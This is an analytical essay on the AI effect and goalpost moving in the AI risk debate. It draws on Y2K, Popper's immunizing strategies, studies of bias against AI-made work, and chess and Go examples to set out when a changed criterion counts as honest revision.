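# Goalpost Moving, the AI Effect and Even Standards in the AI Risk Debate

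## The two habits of argument and the terms needed to compare them

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. AI researchers have complained about it for decades. When a program learns to play chess or read printed text, people who once thought the task needed a mind conclude that it only ever needed computation.

People who warn of disasters have a habit that looks similar. When the disaster doesn't happen, they may explain that the precautions worked or that the danger is still to come. Both habits come up in the debate over the dangers of AI, usually as accusations. A warner is someone who publicly predicts serious or catastrophic harm from AI. Warners and their critics each tend to think the other camp cannot admit when events have gone against it.

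### A chess match and a computer bug

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Earlier programs that played far weaker chess had counted as demonstrations of machine intelligence. Critics replied that Deep Blue had won by brute force, searching enormous numbers of positions, and that it understood nothing about the game. On that view, chess did not require intelligence.

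The reply may well be right. Before such machines existed, nobody knew how much of chess a computer could handle by search, so people learned something about chess as well as about computers from Deep Blue's win. But someone determined never to credit a machine with anything would give the same reply. Such a person is usually accused of goalpost moving, which means stating a criterion and then, after a machine meets it, replacing it without conceding that the machine met it. This accusation is narrower than the AI effect because it requires a particular person who said beforehand that winning at chess would show intelligence, not just a general shift in what the public finds impressive.

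The second case, the Year 2000 bug or Y2K, comes from outside AI. Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by recording years with two digits. The historian Zachary Loeb (2026) gives an example of the fault in *New Initials, Old Issues*. A computer calculating the age of someone born in 1950 would subtract 50 from 99 in 1999 and get 49. A year later it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Some systems would keep running despite the error, some would fill their databases with nonsense and some would stop, and it was very hard to predict how any given system would respond.

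*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that Americans spent about $100 billion on the problem. Very little broke when 1 January 2000 arrived. The committee knew of hundreds of glitches, including late Medicare payments, double-billing by some credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system, but of no serious disruption. Y2K had a quiet outcome, meaning that a harm someone had warned of had not happened by the time in question. People have argued ever since about why it was quiet.

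One side makes a prevention claim: people acted on the warning, and this prevented the harm. Its best evidence comes from tests that companies ran before 2000. Thomas (2017) describes several of them in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* He led international Y2K services for a large consulting firm, so he has a professional stake in the answer. When Chrysler set the clocks at one assembly plant to 31 December 1999, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date functions in a tenth of them. Of that tenth, 4 percent, or about three controllers, had faults. That is a small number, but Kraft regarded every controller as critical to food safety.

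The other side points to places that did little to prepare. The economist John Quiggin had argued before 2000 that most of the spending was a waste. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and that a quasi-official British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Italy was fine, as were the small businesses and schools that had not prepared. If the danger had been as large as the warnings implied, at least some of those who neglected it should have suffered serious harm.

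Defenders of the repairs reply, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, that software companies rolled out patches worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested that late starters had done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised. Quiggin has a good rejoinder to the argument about patches. The standard account held that engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices, which fits badly with the idea that patches from abroad could protect a country. And if they could, Australia should have copied Italy and saved most of its money.

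Two estimates of how many embedded chips would fail are more useful than most of the evidence about Y2K, because analysts had both before the date. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected failures in 2 to 3 percent of these chips, the small processors inside lifts and industrial machinery. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, analysis of tests from the last quarter of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001 percent, a reduction by a factor of at least two thousand. The fear that the machinery of daily life would stop at midnight therefore rested on a huge overestimate, and repairs explain little of why the machinery kept running. The less dramatic risk, that old business software would get billing and stock records wrong, looks real, and repairs probably did prevent a fair amount of that trouble. Nobody can say how much. The committee expected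 that the full extent of the problems would never be known, since companies had no reason to report faults they could quietly fix.

In *Y2K*, written twenty-five years later, Quiggin recalls that "everyone claimed victory" on the day, and he thinks hardly anyone has changed their mind since. The disagreement has carried over into the AI debate. Loeb calls Y2K a challenge that was successfully met, and draws the modest lesson that people should watch how AI becomes part of banking and telecommunications instead of fixating on the end of the world. The forum post *Y2K* presents the episode as a success that people worried about advanced AI should hope to repeat.

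### Why a prevention claim is hard to test

The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation makes the danger look as if it had never been real. In an interview published by the American public radio station WEKU (2024), Loeb said that if you do what needs doing in a crisis, people will often remember the whole thing "as being a joke".

The paradox describes a mistake that people can make about a real danger. It does not help determine whether a given danger was real, because expensive preparation for a false alarm also ends with nothing happening. Someone who cites the paradox in defense of a warning has explained why the public might wrongly dismiss it, but still has to show that the public is wrong.

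That is difficult because a prevention claim is about what would have happened if nobody had acted, which nobody can observe. Occasionally a close comparison exists. Thomas quotes a report on two aluminium plants that ran the same control software. On 31 December 1996, day 366 of a leap year, the software at one plant calculated a zero that it could not handle and shut everything down, damaging equipment. The staff of the sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time, switched to manual control and avoided the same failure. Here the prevention claim is about as secure as such claims get, since the first plant shows what would have happened at the second. Y2K as a whole has no comparison this close, and Italy is a poor substitute because nobody knows how much of its software other people had already fixed.

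A prevention claim can therefore be true even if its defenders cannot prove it. It is also very convenient for them. Quiggin describes the incentives inside a large organisation in the late 1990s. A manager who proposed to fix things only when they broke would gain little if that proved right, and risked being blamed for any serious failure. A manager who ordered a full programme of repairs ran almost no risk, because if nothing went wrong, the manager could always credit the repairs. An explanation that would be available whether or not the danger was real deserves some suspicion, even when it is correct.

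### Rescuing a claim from the evidence

Philosophers of science have long worried about this kind of explanation. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it forbids something, so that an observation could refute it. He also wrote that every theory can be "immunized" against criticism, a word he credited to the philosopher Hans Albert, because a defender can escape any refutation by adding a new assumption (passage reproduced in university slides by Ondráček, 2021). An ad hoc rescue, one invented just for the awkward case, saves the theory, in Popper's words, "only at the price of destroying, or at least lowering, its scientific status".

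Taken strictly, that rule would condemn a good deal of excellent science. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011), a doctoral thesis largely about pseudoscience, explains why. Every prediction depends not only on the claim being tested but also on auxiliary assumptions, such as "the test was sound", which defenders of the claim can blame when the prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's physics predicted, astronomers kept the physics and blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets. They proposed another one, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but gave it up because nobody could find it or explain why it should be invisible. This time Newton's theory was at fault. The reasoning was the same in both cases, and both times astronomers could look for the proposed planet. That is roughly the condition Popper accepted in his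 more cautious moments, when he allowed a defender to change an auxiliary assumption if people could test the new one independently and the theory did not end up predicting less than before.

The bad cases are those that no evidence could ever settle. Boudry, who developed the idea with his supervisor Johan Braeckman, defines an immunizing strategy as an argument from outside a belief system that supports the system by making it more or less invulnerable to criticism or evidence. He uses a separate term for defences within the belief itself, but concedes that the two are often impossible to distinguish. A broad sense is enough for comparing skeptics with warners, so here the term means any defence that would protect a claim from all possible evidence.

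Boudry suggests watching how evenly people use an excuse. An astrologer whose forecast fails may explain that the stars at conception matter as well as those at birth, but not mention conception when the next forecast from a birth date succeeds. Y2K provides a purer example. By Quiggin's account, a few believers in total collapse suggested after New Year that the system really had collapsed and that somebody was hiding the truth. Anyone who holds that view can dismiss a working cash machine as part of the cover-up. Boudry argues that people can end up with a watertight defence without much conscious planning, so none of this has to be dishonest.

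A likelihood ratio helps to weigh an excuse. It is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Anna rings her neighbour's doorbell to find out whether the neighbour is away, and nobody answers. If the neighbour is away, silence is certain. If the neighbour is at home, there might still be silence one time in ten, because she is asleep or in the bath. Silence is therefore ten times as probable if the neighbour is away, so the likelihood ratio is ten.

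Anna's reasoning depends on an auxiliary assumption, that the bell works. If the bell is broken, silence is certain whether or not the neighbour is at home, so the ratio drops to one and Anna has learned nothing. Her husband, who is sure that the neighbour is at home, says that the bell must be broken. He could be right, and Anna can check by pressing the button again and listening at the door. Suppose she hears it ring. If he then says that the neighbour must have gone deaf, and later that the neighbour must be hiding, he is using an immunizing strategy.

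When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the danger may never have been real, or people may have dealt with it well. We would expect the same outcome in either case, so the outcome alone does little to show which explanation is right. It is much more useful to know that nothing went wrong in places that took no precautions, which is why people arguing over Y2K keep coming back to Italy.

### Two kinds of skeptic

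The word "skeptic" covers two positions in arguments about AI. A capability skeptic doubts that AI systems have, or will soon have, a given ability or real intelligence. A risk skeptic doubts that AI poses a catastrophic danger. Many people are both, but someone can be one without being the other.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not reliably reason or understand. In May 2023 he also urged US senators to require safety reviews before companies deploy AI widely. These positions are consistent, since the wide use of an unreliable machine is a reason for rules. Andrew Ng takes nearly the opposite position. He has spent much of his career building AI systems and promoting their uses, but Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) report in *AI Risk Skepticism* that he considers the future too uncertain for worries about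 advanced AI to be worth much now, and would rather deal with immediate problems.

Ng is an imperfect example, because some of his doubt is about how soon such AI will come. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, takes very capable AI seriously, but in 2019 he still put the chance of things going well by default at 90 percent. Readers may disagree about whether the other 10 percent makes him a risk skeptic or a warner.

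Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also distinguish denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from skeptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. Their classification is not neutral, because they oppose both groups and sort the doubts by the kind of mistake they think each one involves. It does show how often skepticism about AI's progress serves as a premise for skepticism about its risks. A common argument is that machines far cleverer than people are centuries away, so nobody needs to worry about them yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom they quote, says the worry comes from confusing real advances in one part of AI with the far harder job of building a sentient intelligence with a will of its own. If such a premise fails, that argument for calm fails too, though a risk skeptic may have others.

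This matters for any comparison because the two camps' claims are tested by different evidence. A new ability in a machine is direct evidence about a capability skeptic's claims. It is relevant to a risk skeptic's argument only if that argument depended on the machine lacking the ability. Another year without catastrophe is some evidence against the warners, depending on what they predicted and by when, but it doesn't count against someone who only doubts that the machines are intelligent.

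Someone who says, after computers mastered chess, that chess never needed intelligence is disputing what that event meant. Someone who warned of a danger that hasn't appeared may say that the precautions worked, or that the danger is still ahead, to explain why nothing has happened. Are these the same kind of argument? And do the people who judge the debate apply one rule to both, or do they call it learning when their own side does it and an excuse when the other side does?

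## The AI effect: what it claims and what evidence supports it

Unless the AI effect is real, it isn't worth comparing with the way people who warn about AI risks explain why a predicted harm didn't happen. Most writers who mention the effect offer a saying as evidence. AI researchers have repeated these sayings for more than fifty years, and the humor in several of them has probably done more than any data to popularize the idea.

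### Who said what, and when

In *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, Pamela McCorduck recalled that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "but that's not thinking". *Pamela McCorduck* (dusan, 2016) dates the book's first edition to 1979, and *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), an inquiry into the origins of sayings, dates the line to the same year. So critics were saying this about checkers programs almost two decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though the complaint can look recent because writers often cite the book's second edition, from 2004.

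McCorduck's other well-known phrase, the "odd paradox", appears more than two hundred pages later in the 2004 edition, probably in the long part she added for that edition. The paradox is that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Rodney Brooks made a related point to *Wired* in 2002, saying that once people understand how some piece of intelligence works, they call it "just a computation". Brooks, a roboticist, also thinks that fears of advanced AI rest on a confusion, so someone can complain about the AI effect without warning about AI's dangers.

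John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is supposed to have said that as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore. Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all credit him with the remark in popular books, but all three rely on one article from 2012. O'Toole could trace the attribution back only to October 2011, when the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer made it after McCarthy's death. McCarthy may well have said it, but its appearance in three books makes it seem much better documented than it is.

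The computer scientist Larry Tesler did coin an adage about AI, but it is usually misquoted. "Tesler's theorem" usually appears as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", roughly as Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979. In *CV*, an annotated list of his own adages, Tesler corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and dates it to about 1970. He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. When a machine can do something, they have to conclude that it doesn't require intelligence, and Tesler thought they reasoned the same way about animals. Garry Kasparov, in 2017, is the only later author on O'Toole's list who quotes the theorem correctly.

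The idea is older than any of these lines. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that people feel "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine once they understand it well enough to predict what it will do. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) takes this to mean that Turing expected experts to explain machine intelligence away. It also treats the AI effect as the opposite of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see a mind in a simple program, which is named after a 1966 chatbot. Turing had noticed that tendency too, and remarked that playing chess against a machine felt like playing against something alive. But his comment about experts was about how understanding a machine affects people, and he didn't accuse them of setting a standard and then changing it.

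Together, the sayings show that AI researchers felt for decades that outsiders were denying them credit. The researchers may have been right, but they had a stake in getting that credit, and the sayings don't record how often a program succeeded and onlookers were impressed. Some of the anonymous sayings may not even be complaints. For example, "If it works, it isn't AI", which O'Toole dates to 1984, could also be a joke about a field that had promised too much.

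### Three claims under one name

Tesler's correction of the misquotation changes the subject of the claim from the field called AI to intelligence. People use "the AI effect" for both claims and for something in between, so it helps to separate them and ask what would count as evidence for each.

One claim is that successful techniques lose the label "AI". Researchers could check this with dated records of how universities, journals and companies classified a technique before and after it worked. For example, an early goal of AI was to get computers to do symbolic mathematics, such as factoring polynomials, differentiating and integrating. According to O'Toole, researchers did this so well that the work moved out of AI and became part of the study of algorithms. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) describes the same thing on a larger scale, saying that AI research had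 produced useful and widespread technology even though the field appeared to have achieved very little.

I don't think anyone needs to dispute this claim, at least for the twentieth century, but it implies very little about what people think intelligence is. O'Toole's earliest entry, from 1971, credits the AI researcher Bertram Raphael with calling AI a collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. On that definition, every solved problem automatically stops being AI, even if nobody is prejudiced against machines. Researchers also had reason to drop the name during the "AI winters", when the field was out of favour and the name hurt them. The pattern may have ended, since companies now eagerly advertise working products as AI, and O'Toole suspects that the old attitude is obsolete.

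Another claim is that onlookers deny that a particular system is intelligent. Examples are easy to find, but a denial is evidence of bias only if it would have been made regardless of the facts, and it may often simply be true. *AI Evaluation* (2014) makes this point using a definition from Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who described AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. A machine can do such tasks without being intelligent, and *AI Evaluation* counts this among the reasons for AI's success. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* discusses unbeatable checkers programs and a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and suggests that people should marvel at how much such machines do without any genuine intelligence.

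To show that people are denying something for reasons other than the facts, researchers would need to keep the facts constant. They could show everyone the same piece of work, tell half of them that a machine made it, and see whether that half rates it lower.

The last claim, and the closest to Tesler's own words, is that people change their definition of intelligence. The AI effect in the strict sense requires this, because people can stop counting an ability as intelligence only if they counted it before. The evidence would have to show that a particular ability became less important to people's idea of intelligence after machines acquired it. A nearly ideal study would have asked the same few hundred people in 2015 and again in 2017 how much intelligence it takes to play Go.

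People can hold these views in almost any combination. In *History of AI and Internet*, a mailing-list discussion from June 2026, one contributor defends counting older rule-based programs as AI whether or not they learned anything. Yet the same person insists, in almost the same words as Brooks's "just a computation", that language models do not think, that they only compute, and that there is "NO ONE HOME".

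### What critics wrote about Go

*The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) gives a much fuller case than any of the sayings. It concerns Go, a board game with simple rules but too many possible moves for the kind of search that had worked in chess. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned the game through deep learning (training large neural networks), beat the champion Lee Sedol.

Shortly before the match, Krašovec writes, computer scientists expected such a win to be at least a decade away. People described Go as a game of creative intuition, like an artist's, and concluded that a machine that could only compute would never master it. After the match, he argues, people came to see Go as mere mathematics.

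He supports this with passages from critics of AI. James Bridle, writing in *The Guardian* in 2023, placed Go and chess in a "narrow domain of puzzles" and contrasted such puzzles with imagination and creativity. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, used AlphaGo to illustrate that AI "is simply not as smart as people hope or fear". They pointed out that life is more complicated than Go, which has fixed rules and a closed environment. Kate Crawford explained in *Atlas of AI* (2021) that game engines play millions of games, run statistical analyses and then play millions more. "This is not magic", she wrote; "it is statistical analysis at scale." Meredith Broussard wrote in a 2018 book that AlphaGo is not an intelligent machine, because it has no consciousness.

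Krašovec answers each of these objections. Go already had fixed rules before 2016, when people thought playing it well took exceptional imagination. Crawford's description is accurate, but it doesn't explain why statistical analysis on that scale couldn't be intelligence. Someone could equally say that Lee Sedol's brain was only firing neurons. And a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't imply that it lacks intelligence.

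I find the reply to Crawford convincing, since any mind looks mechanical if you describe its mechanism. The reply to Gray and Suri is weaker, because they could agree that Go takes great skill and still say that a program with no other skill isn't very smart.

Krašovec also tries to explain why people react like this. He starts from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. People experience their awareness but cannot observe the computation that makes them intelligent, so they find it hard to imagine intelligence without awareness. They also readily attribute awareness to other things, such as puppets and cartoon characters. This is harmless as long as they know it's an illusion, and they could be sure of that with ELIZA because the program was so obviously crude.

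A machine that behaves intelligently makes the illusion harder to control. Suppose Maria watches AlphaGo and admits that it is intelligent. She then feels intuitively that it must also be aware, yet she is certain that it isn't. The easiest way to resolve the conflict is to decide that AlphaGo was never intelligent. According to Krašovec, this drives the AI effect. He regards the effect as an ethical failing as well as a mistake, and compares it to the way people once denied the intelligence of women and of other races, but he thinks reflection can correct it.

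Krašovec's explanation is ingenious, but only Broussard's passage, which mentions consciousness, clearly fits it. Crawford talks about statistics, and Gray and Suri talk about how narrow the game is. Krašovec attributes an aversion to non-conscious intelligence to all of them, but offers no test that could distinguish this aversion from the reasons they gave.

The bigger difficulty is that the people from before 2016 are not the same as the people from after it. Krašovec doesn't quote Bridle, Gray, Suri, Crawford or Broussard as saying before the match that a win at Go would demonstrate intelligence, so they may never have thought so. He has documented a change in the discussion, which could happen without anyone changing their criterion, because people who had set the test at Go and were satisfied by AlphaGo had no reason to write a book about the stupidity of AI.

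He also offers little evidence of what people thought before the match. His two sources are a 2014 *Wired* article and a 2019 book by Marcus du Sautoy, written when everyone knew the result. The computer scientists who thought a win was ten years off evidently believed a machine could do it, which is hard to reconcile with a general conviction that Go was by definition beyond machines.

Krašovec says that the AI effect was fairly rare while AI was weak and has spread as AI has improved, yet he also quotes McCorduck, whose chorus of critics was already active in 1979. He defines intelligence as making autonomous and effective decisions in response to an environment, and says that early AI lacked it because it only applied preset rules. By that definition, the critics were right about the programs of their day. McCorduck later described the opposite trend. In a short essay for the website Edge,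 she wrote that the question of whether machines can think was hotly debated for decades until the answer became "Of course", and that the people who cared most about it had grown too old to ask it with any conviction. Both writers are giving their impressions, and deciding between them would take a systematic sample of what people wrote in each decade.

### Experiments on what makes people human

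Experiments can address the problem of differences between people. If researchers randomly split participants into two groups and tell only one group about progress in AI, any reliable difference between the groups' answers should be due to that information.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then both at Stanford, did this after noticing how defensively people talked about AlphaGo. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, describes their method. They drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were things that AI can also do to some degree:

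- doing computations, using logic, implementing rules and forecasting the future
- using language, communicating and remembering things
- recognising faces, detecting sounds and sensing temperatures

They considered the other ten distinctively human:

- having culture, holding beliefs, being moral and being spiritual
- having desires, feeling happy and feeling love
- having a sense of humour, a personality and relationships

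Two hundred people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. They rated humans higher on all 20, slightly on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones. This confirmed that the researchers' two groups of attributes made sense to other people.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, such as morality and relationships.

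Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to rule out other explanations, bringing the total to five studies with 5,111 participants. In one, they tested whether the result came just from thinking of something non-human in human terms, and in another, whether participants were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the result.

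The researchers had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, but this didn't happen. People who had just read about clever machines considered logic and language just as essential to being human as everyone else did.

Santoro and Monin call their result "the AI Effect", an unfortunate name because the prediction that failed is the one closest to the usual meaning of the term. If people stop valuing an ability once machines have it, the rating for logic should have gone down. Instead, people kept their old criteria and gave more weight to others. Logic then makes up a smaller share of the total, and Santoro and Monin refer to the "relative importance" of the distinctive traits in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). But people can decide that love matters more than they used to think without changing their view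 of logic.

The experiments also measured ideas about humanity, and participants did not have to say whether logic or any other trait on the list requires intelligence. They therefore only partly support the claim about changing definitions. They show that news about AI can change which traits people emphasise when they define a human being, but they provide no direct evidence that anyone redefined intelligence or denied that a system had it. The experiments are also getting old, since participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT came out. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened by them.

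There doesn't seem to be a direct replication yet, but a related study did find the missing downgrade. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 920 people in China. The experiments concerned agency, meaning the capacity to think and act, which includes abilities such as planning and communication. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT have reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner are still in their infancy, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans").

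The average was 4.65 among people who had read about highly capable robots, 5.01 in the control group and 5.20 among those who had read about feeble ones. A second, preregistered experiment repeated the comparison between capable and feeble robots, and the averages were 4.85 and 5.27. Ratings for desires, emotions and personality stayed above 6 in both groups. This is almost the reverse of Santoro and Monin's result, because the shared abilities were rated lower after people read about capable robots, while ratings of the distinctive ones didn't change.

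Xu and colleagues think that the choice of traits explains part of the conflict. Earlier studies included abilities that machines have long had, such as computation and detecting sounds, which may never have seemed very important to being human. They also note that everyone in their second experiment read about robots of some kind, which may have kept the ratings for emotions and desires high in both groups.

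Their scale suggests a simpler explanation, though, because participants used it to compare humans with robots. A participant who had just learned that modern robots are good planners might reasonably decide that planning is more essential to robots than they had realised, and move their answer towards the robot end. Their answer would drop even if they considered planning as important to humans as before. Santoro and Monin's scale, which covered humans alone, avoids this problem, and the drop didn't appear on it.

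Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to a threat to human distinctiveness, the feeling that the line between people and machines is blurring, but their results suggest this plays a modest role. In the second experiment, that feeling accounted for about a fifth of the total effect. In the third, they manipulated the threat directly by telling some people that robots' behaviour is enough to show humanlike agency and others that it isn't. The two groups' ratings differed by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. The study is some evidence that people downgrade what machines can do, but I wouldn't rely much on it until someone repeats the experiment with a scale that doesn't mention robots.

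### The same work under a different label

Research on art comes closest to directly testing whether people deny machines credit because they are machines. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023, *Defending humankind*) found that people liked the same artwork less, saw it as less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The difference was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues conclude that people mark down AI art to protect a view of the world in which creativity belongs to humans.

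*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports an experiment in which 709 people from a representative American sample each judged two paintings. When the first painting was labeled as made by AI, people thought it was less creative and worth less money, and guessed that it had taken less time to make. They also found a painting with a human label more creative if they had just seen one with an AI label. As in Santoro and Monin's study, the presence of AI raised people's opinion of something human. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) reports experiments in which people felt less empathy in response to art that they believed a machine had made.

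The bias is fairly well established, but people may have sensible reasons for it. Many shoppers will pay more for a hand-knitted jumper than for an identical factory-made one, even though they know machines can knit. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* describes similar attitudes to art. Viewers look for traces of the artist's effort and insight, and if they think of AI as a tool like a brush, the person who used it can remain the author. A "made by AI" label is therefore informative to anyone who cares how a picture was made, and the people who guessed that the AI painting had taken less time were presumably right.

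Ratings of practical work are harder to explain this way. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 people in the Netherlands to judge slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same three slogans, credited at random to a human professional or an AI system. People rated the slogans' quality lower when AI was credited. Yet a slogan's quality depends on whether it persuades people, so how long somebody worked on it should make no difference.

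Even here, the raters might have had good reason to rely on the label, because slogans are difficult to judge and someone who has seen a lot of bland machine-written copy could reasonably treat the label as a clue to quality. Nikolova and colleagues also found that the wider effects were small or uneven. Crediting AI made the task feel only slightly less meaningful. It made people about 13 percent less likely to offer a slogan of their own, but that result came mostly from the Dutch participants. An earlier study by other researchers, which measured effort differently, found that an AI label made people try harder.

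These experiments come closer than any other evidence to supporting the claim that people deny credit to particular systems for reasons other than the quality of the work. They are about creativity and quality, so applying them to intelligence takes an extra step. They also don't test whether people's standards change. The people in Millet and colleagues' experiments who were hardest on AI art believed that creativity is uniquely human. Someone with that belief would have marked down a computer's painting in 1973 for the same reason, so they are keeping to an old standard, perhaps stubbornly, rather than moving the goalpost.

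### The proofs of 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had long been open, which looks like an ideal opportunity to observe the AI effect. Research mathematics arguably requires intelligence about as much as anything else people do. Once a computer has checked every line of a proof, a critic can hardly say that the machine failed, only that it succeeded without thinking. The effect has also appeared in mathematics before, when people stopped regarding computer algebra as AI.

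The proofs count as an example, though, only if a named mathematician or critic had said that such a proof would take real intelligence and then put it down to search or pattern matching. General denials from earlier in the year are not enough. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the term's history published in January, the linguist Emily Bender maintains that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. The mailing-list contributor who said that language models only compute was writing in June. Neither was reacting to the proofs, and if they went on to say the same things about them, they would be applying an old opinion to a new case. Without statements from the same person before and after the proofs, the proofs don't yet add to the evidence for the AI effect.

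## When a changed criterion is goalpost moving and when it is learning

An accuser who wants to show that somebody moved a goalpost, over the proofs of 2026 or anything else, has to establish four things:

1. One person or organisation set both the old criterion and the new one.
2. They set the old criterion in advance and presented it as sufficient, meaning that any machine that met it would have the ability in question.
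3. A machine met it.
4. They then replaced it without conceding that the machine had met it.

Accusers most often forget that the old and new criteria must come from the same speaker. Capability skeptics are a group of different people, and a group can seem to change its mind when none of its members has, as may have happened with Go.

The old statement must also be one the person actually made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. But Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts back to their sources, found that Minsky denied having said it and that other researchers accused the reporter of making things up. The reporter also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

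The word "sufficient" matters most. Suppose Leo's mother tells him that he can't have a dog while he can't even keep a houseplant alive. Leo keeps a fern alive for a year, and his mother then asks who will walk the dog in January. She hasn't moved the goalposts, though Leo will feel cheated, because she only said that keeping a plant alive was necessary. If she had promised him a dog for keeping a plant alive, she would have made that sufficient, and her question would be goalpost moving.

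Skeptical remarks about AI usually resemble what Leo's mother said. "A machine that can't do this isn't intelligent" does not imply that a machine that can do it is. But a skeptic who keeps pointing to a failure is treating it as evidence, and so has to count success as evidence too. A critic who mentioned every month that chatbots couldn't count the letters in a word, and who treats it as unimportant when they learn to, hasn't moved a goalpost but hasn't been entirely honest either.

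People also confuse a test with the ability it stands for. A learner can pass a driving test by memorising the examiner's three usual routes. If the examiners find out and change the routes, they change the test but keep the same idea of good driving. But anyone can call a test bad once they dislike the result. That the test was sound is an auxiliary assumption, so under Popper's cautious rule there should be some way to check the complaint independently of the unwelcome pass. The examiners can check it by taking the learner down an unfamiliar road.

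A recent accusation shows how much evidence a charge of goalpost moving requires. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, responded to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra by announcing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, had arrived. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write a definition of AGI but now pointed to ten requirements from a bet, some of them much harder to meet. This establishes that the same person put forward both standards. Forrester would also have to show that Marcus had presented the definition as sufficient, that Astra met it, and that he took up the ten requirements only afterwards.

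### Chess

AI researchers, rather than AI's critics, tied chess most firmly to intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The year before, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser thinks this view of chess may explain some of the field's early optimism, because if solving chess was roughly equivalent to solving intelligence, a decent chess program meant that the rest of intelligence was close.

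Leading AI researchers had stopped believing that good chess required general intelligence long before Deep Blue. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck describe this as something young researchers had believed in the 1950s and 60s. They remarked that it was no use saying now that somebody should have noticed all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional. When Deep Blue won in 1997, John McCarthy complained in *Science* that computer chess had turned into a sport, as if geneticists had spent the century breeding fruit flies to race. Dropping the criterion counts as learning because these researchers did it at least fourteen years before a machine met it, when it didn't help anyone deny a machine credit.

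Douglas Hofstadter is a harder case, because he still held his criterion when machines met it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered that there might be, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He was therefore treating the ability to beat everyone at chess as a sufficient sign of general intelligence, eighteen years before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

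In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost their first match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that a player can bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

Hofstadter could not consistently believe that championship chess takes general intelligence, that Deep Blue played championship chess, and that Deep Blue had no general intelligence. He gave up the first belief. There was plenty of independent evidence for the third, since Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess and its designers could explain how it picked a move. He therefore had good reason to keep it, even if that may look convenient because it flatters people. He also said plainly which of his beliefs had been wrong, so this is an honest revision.

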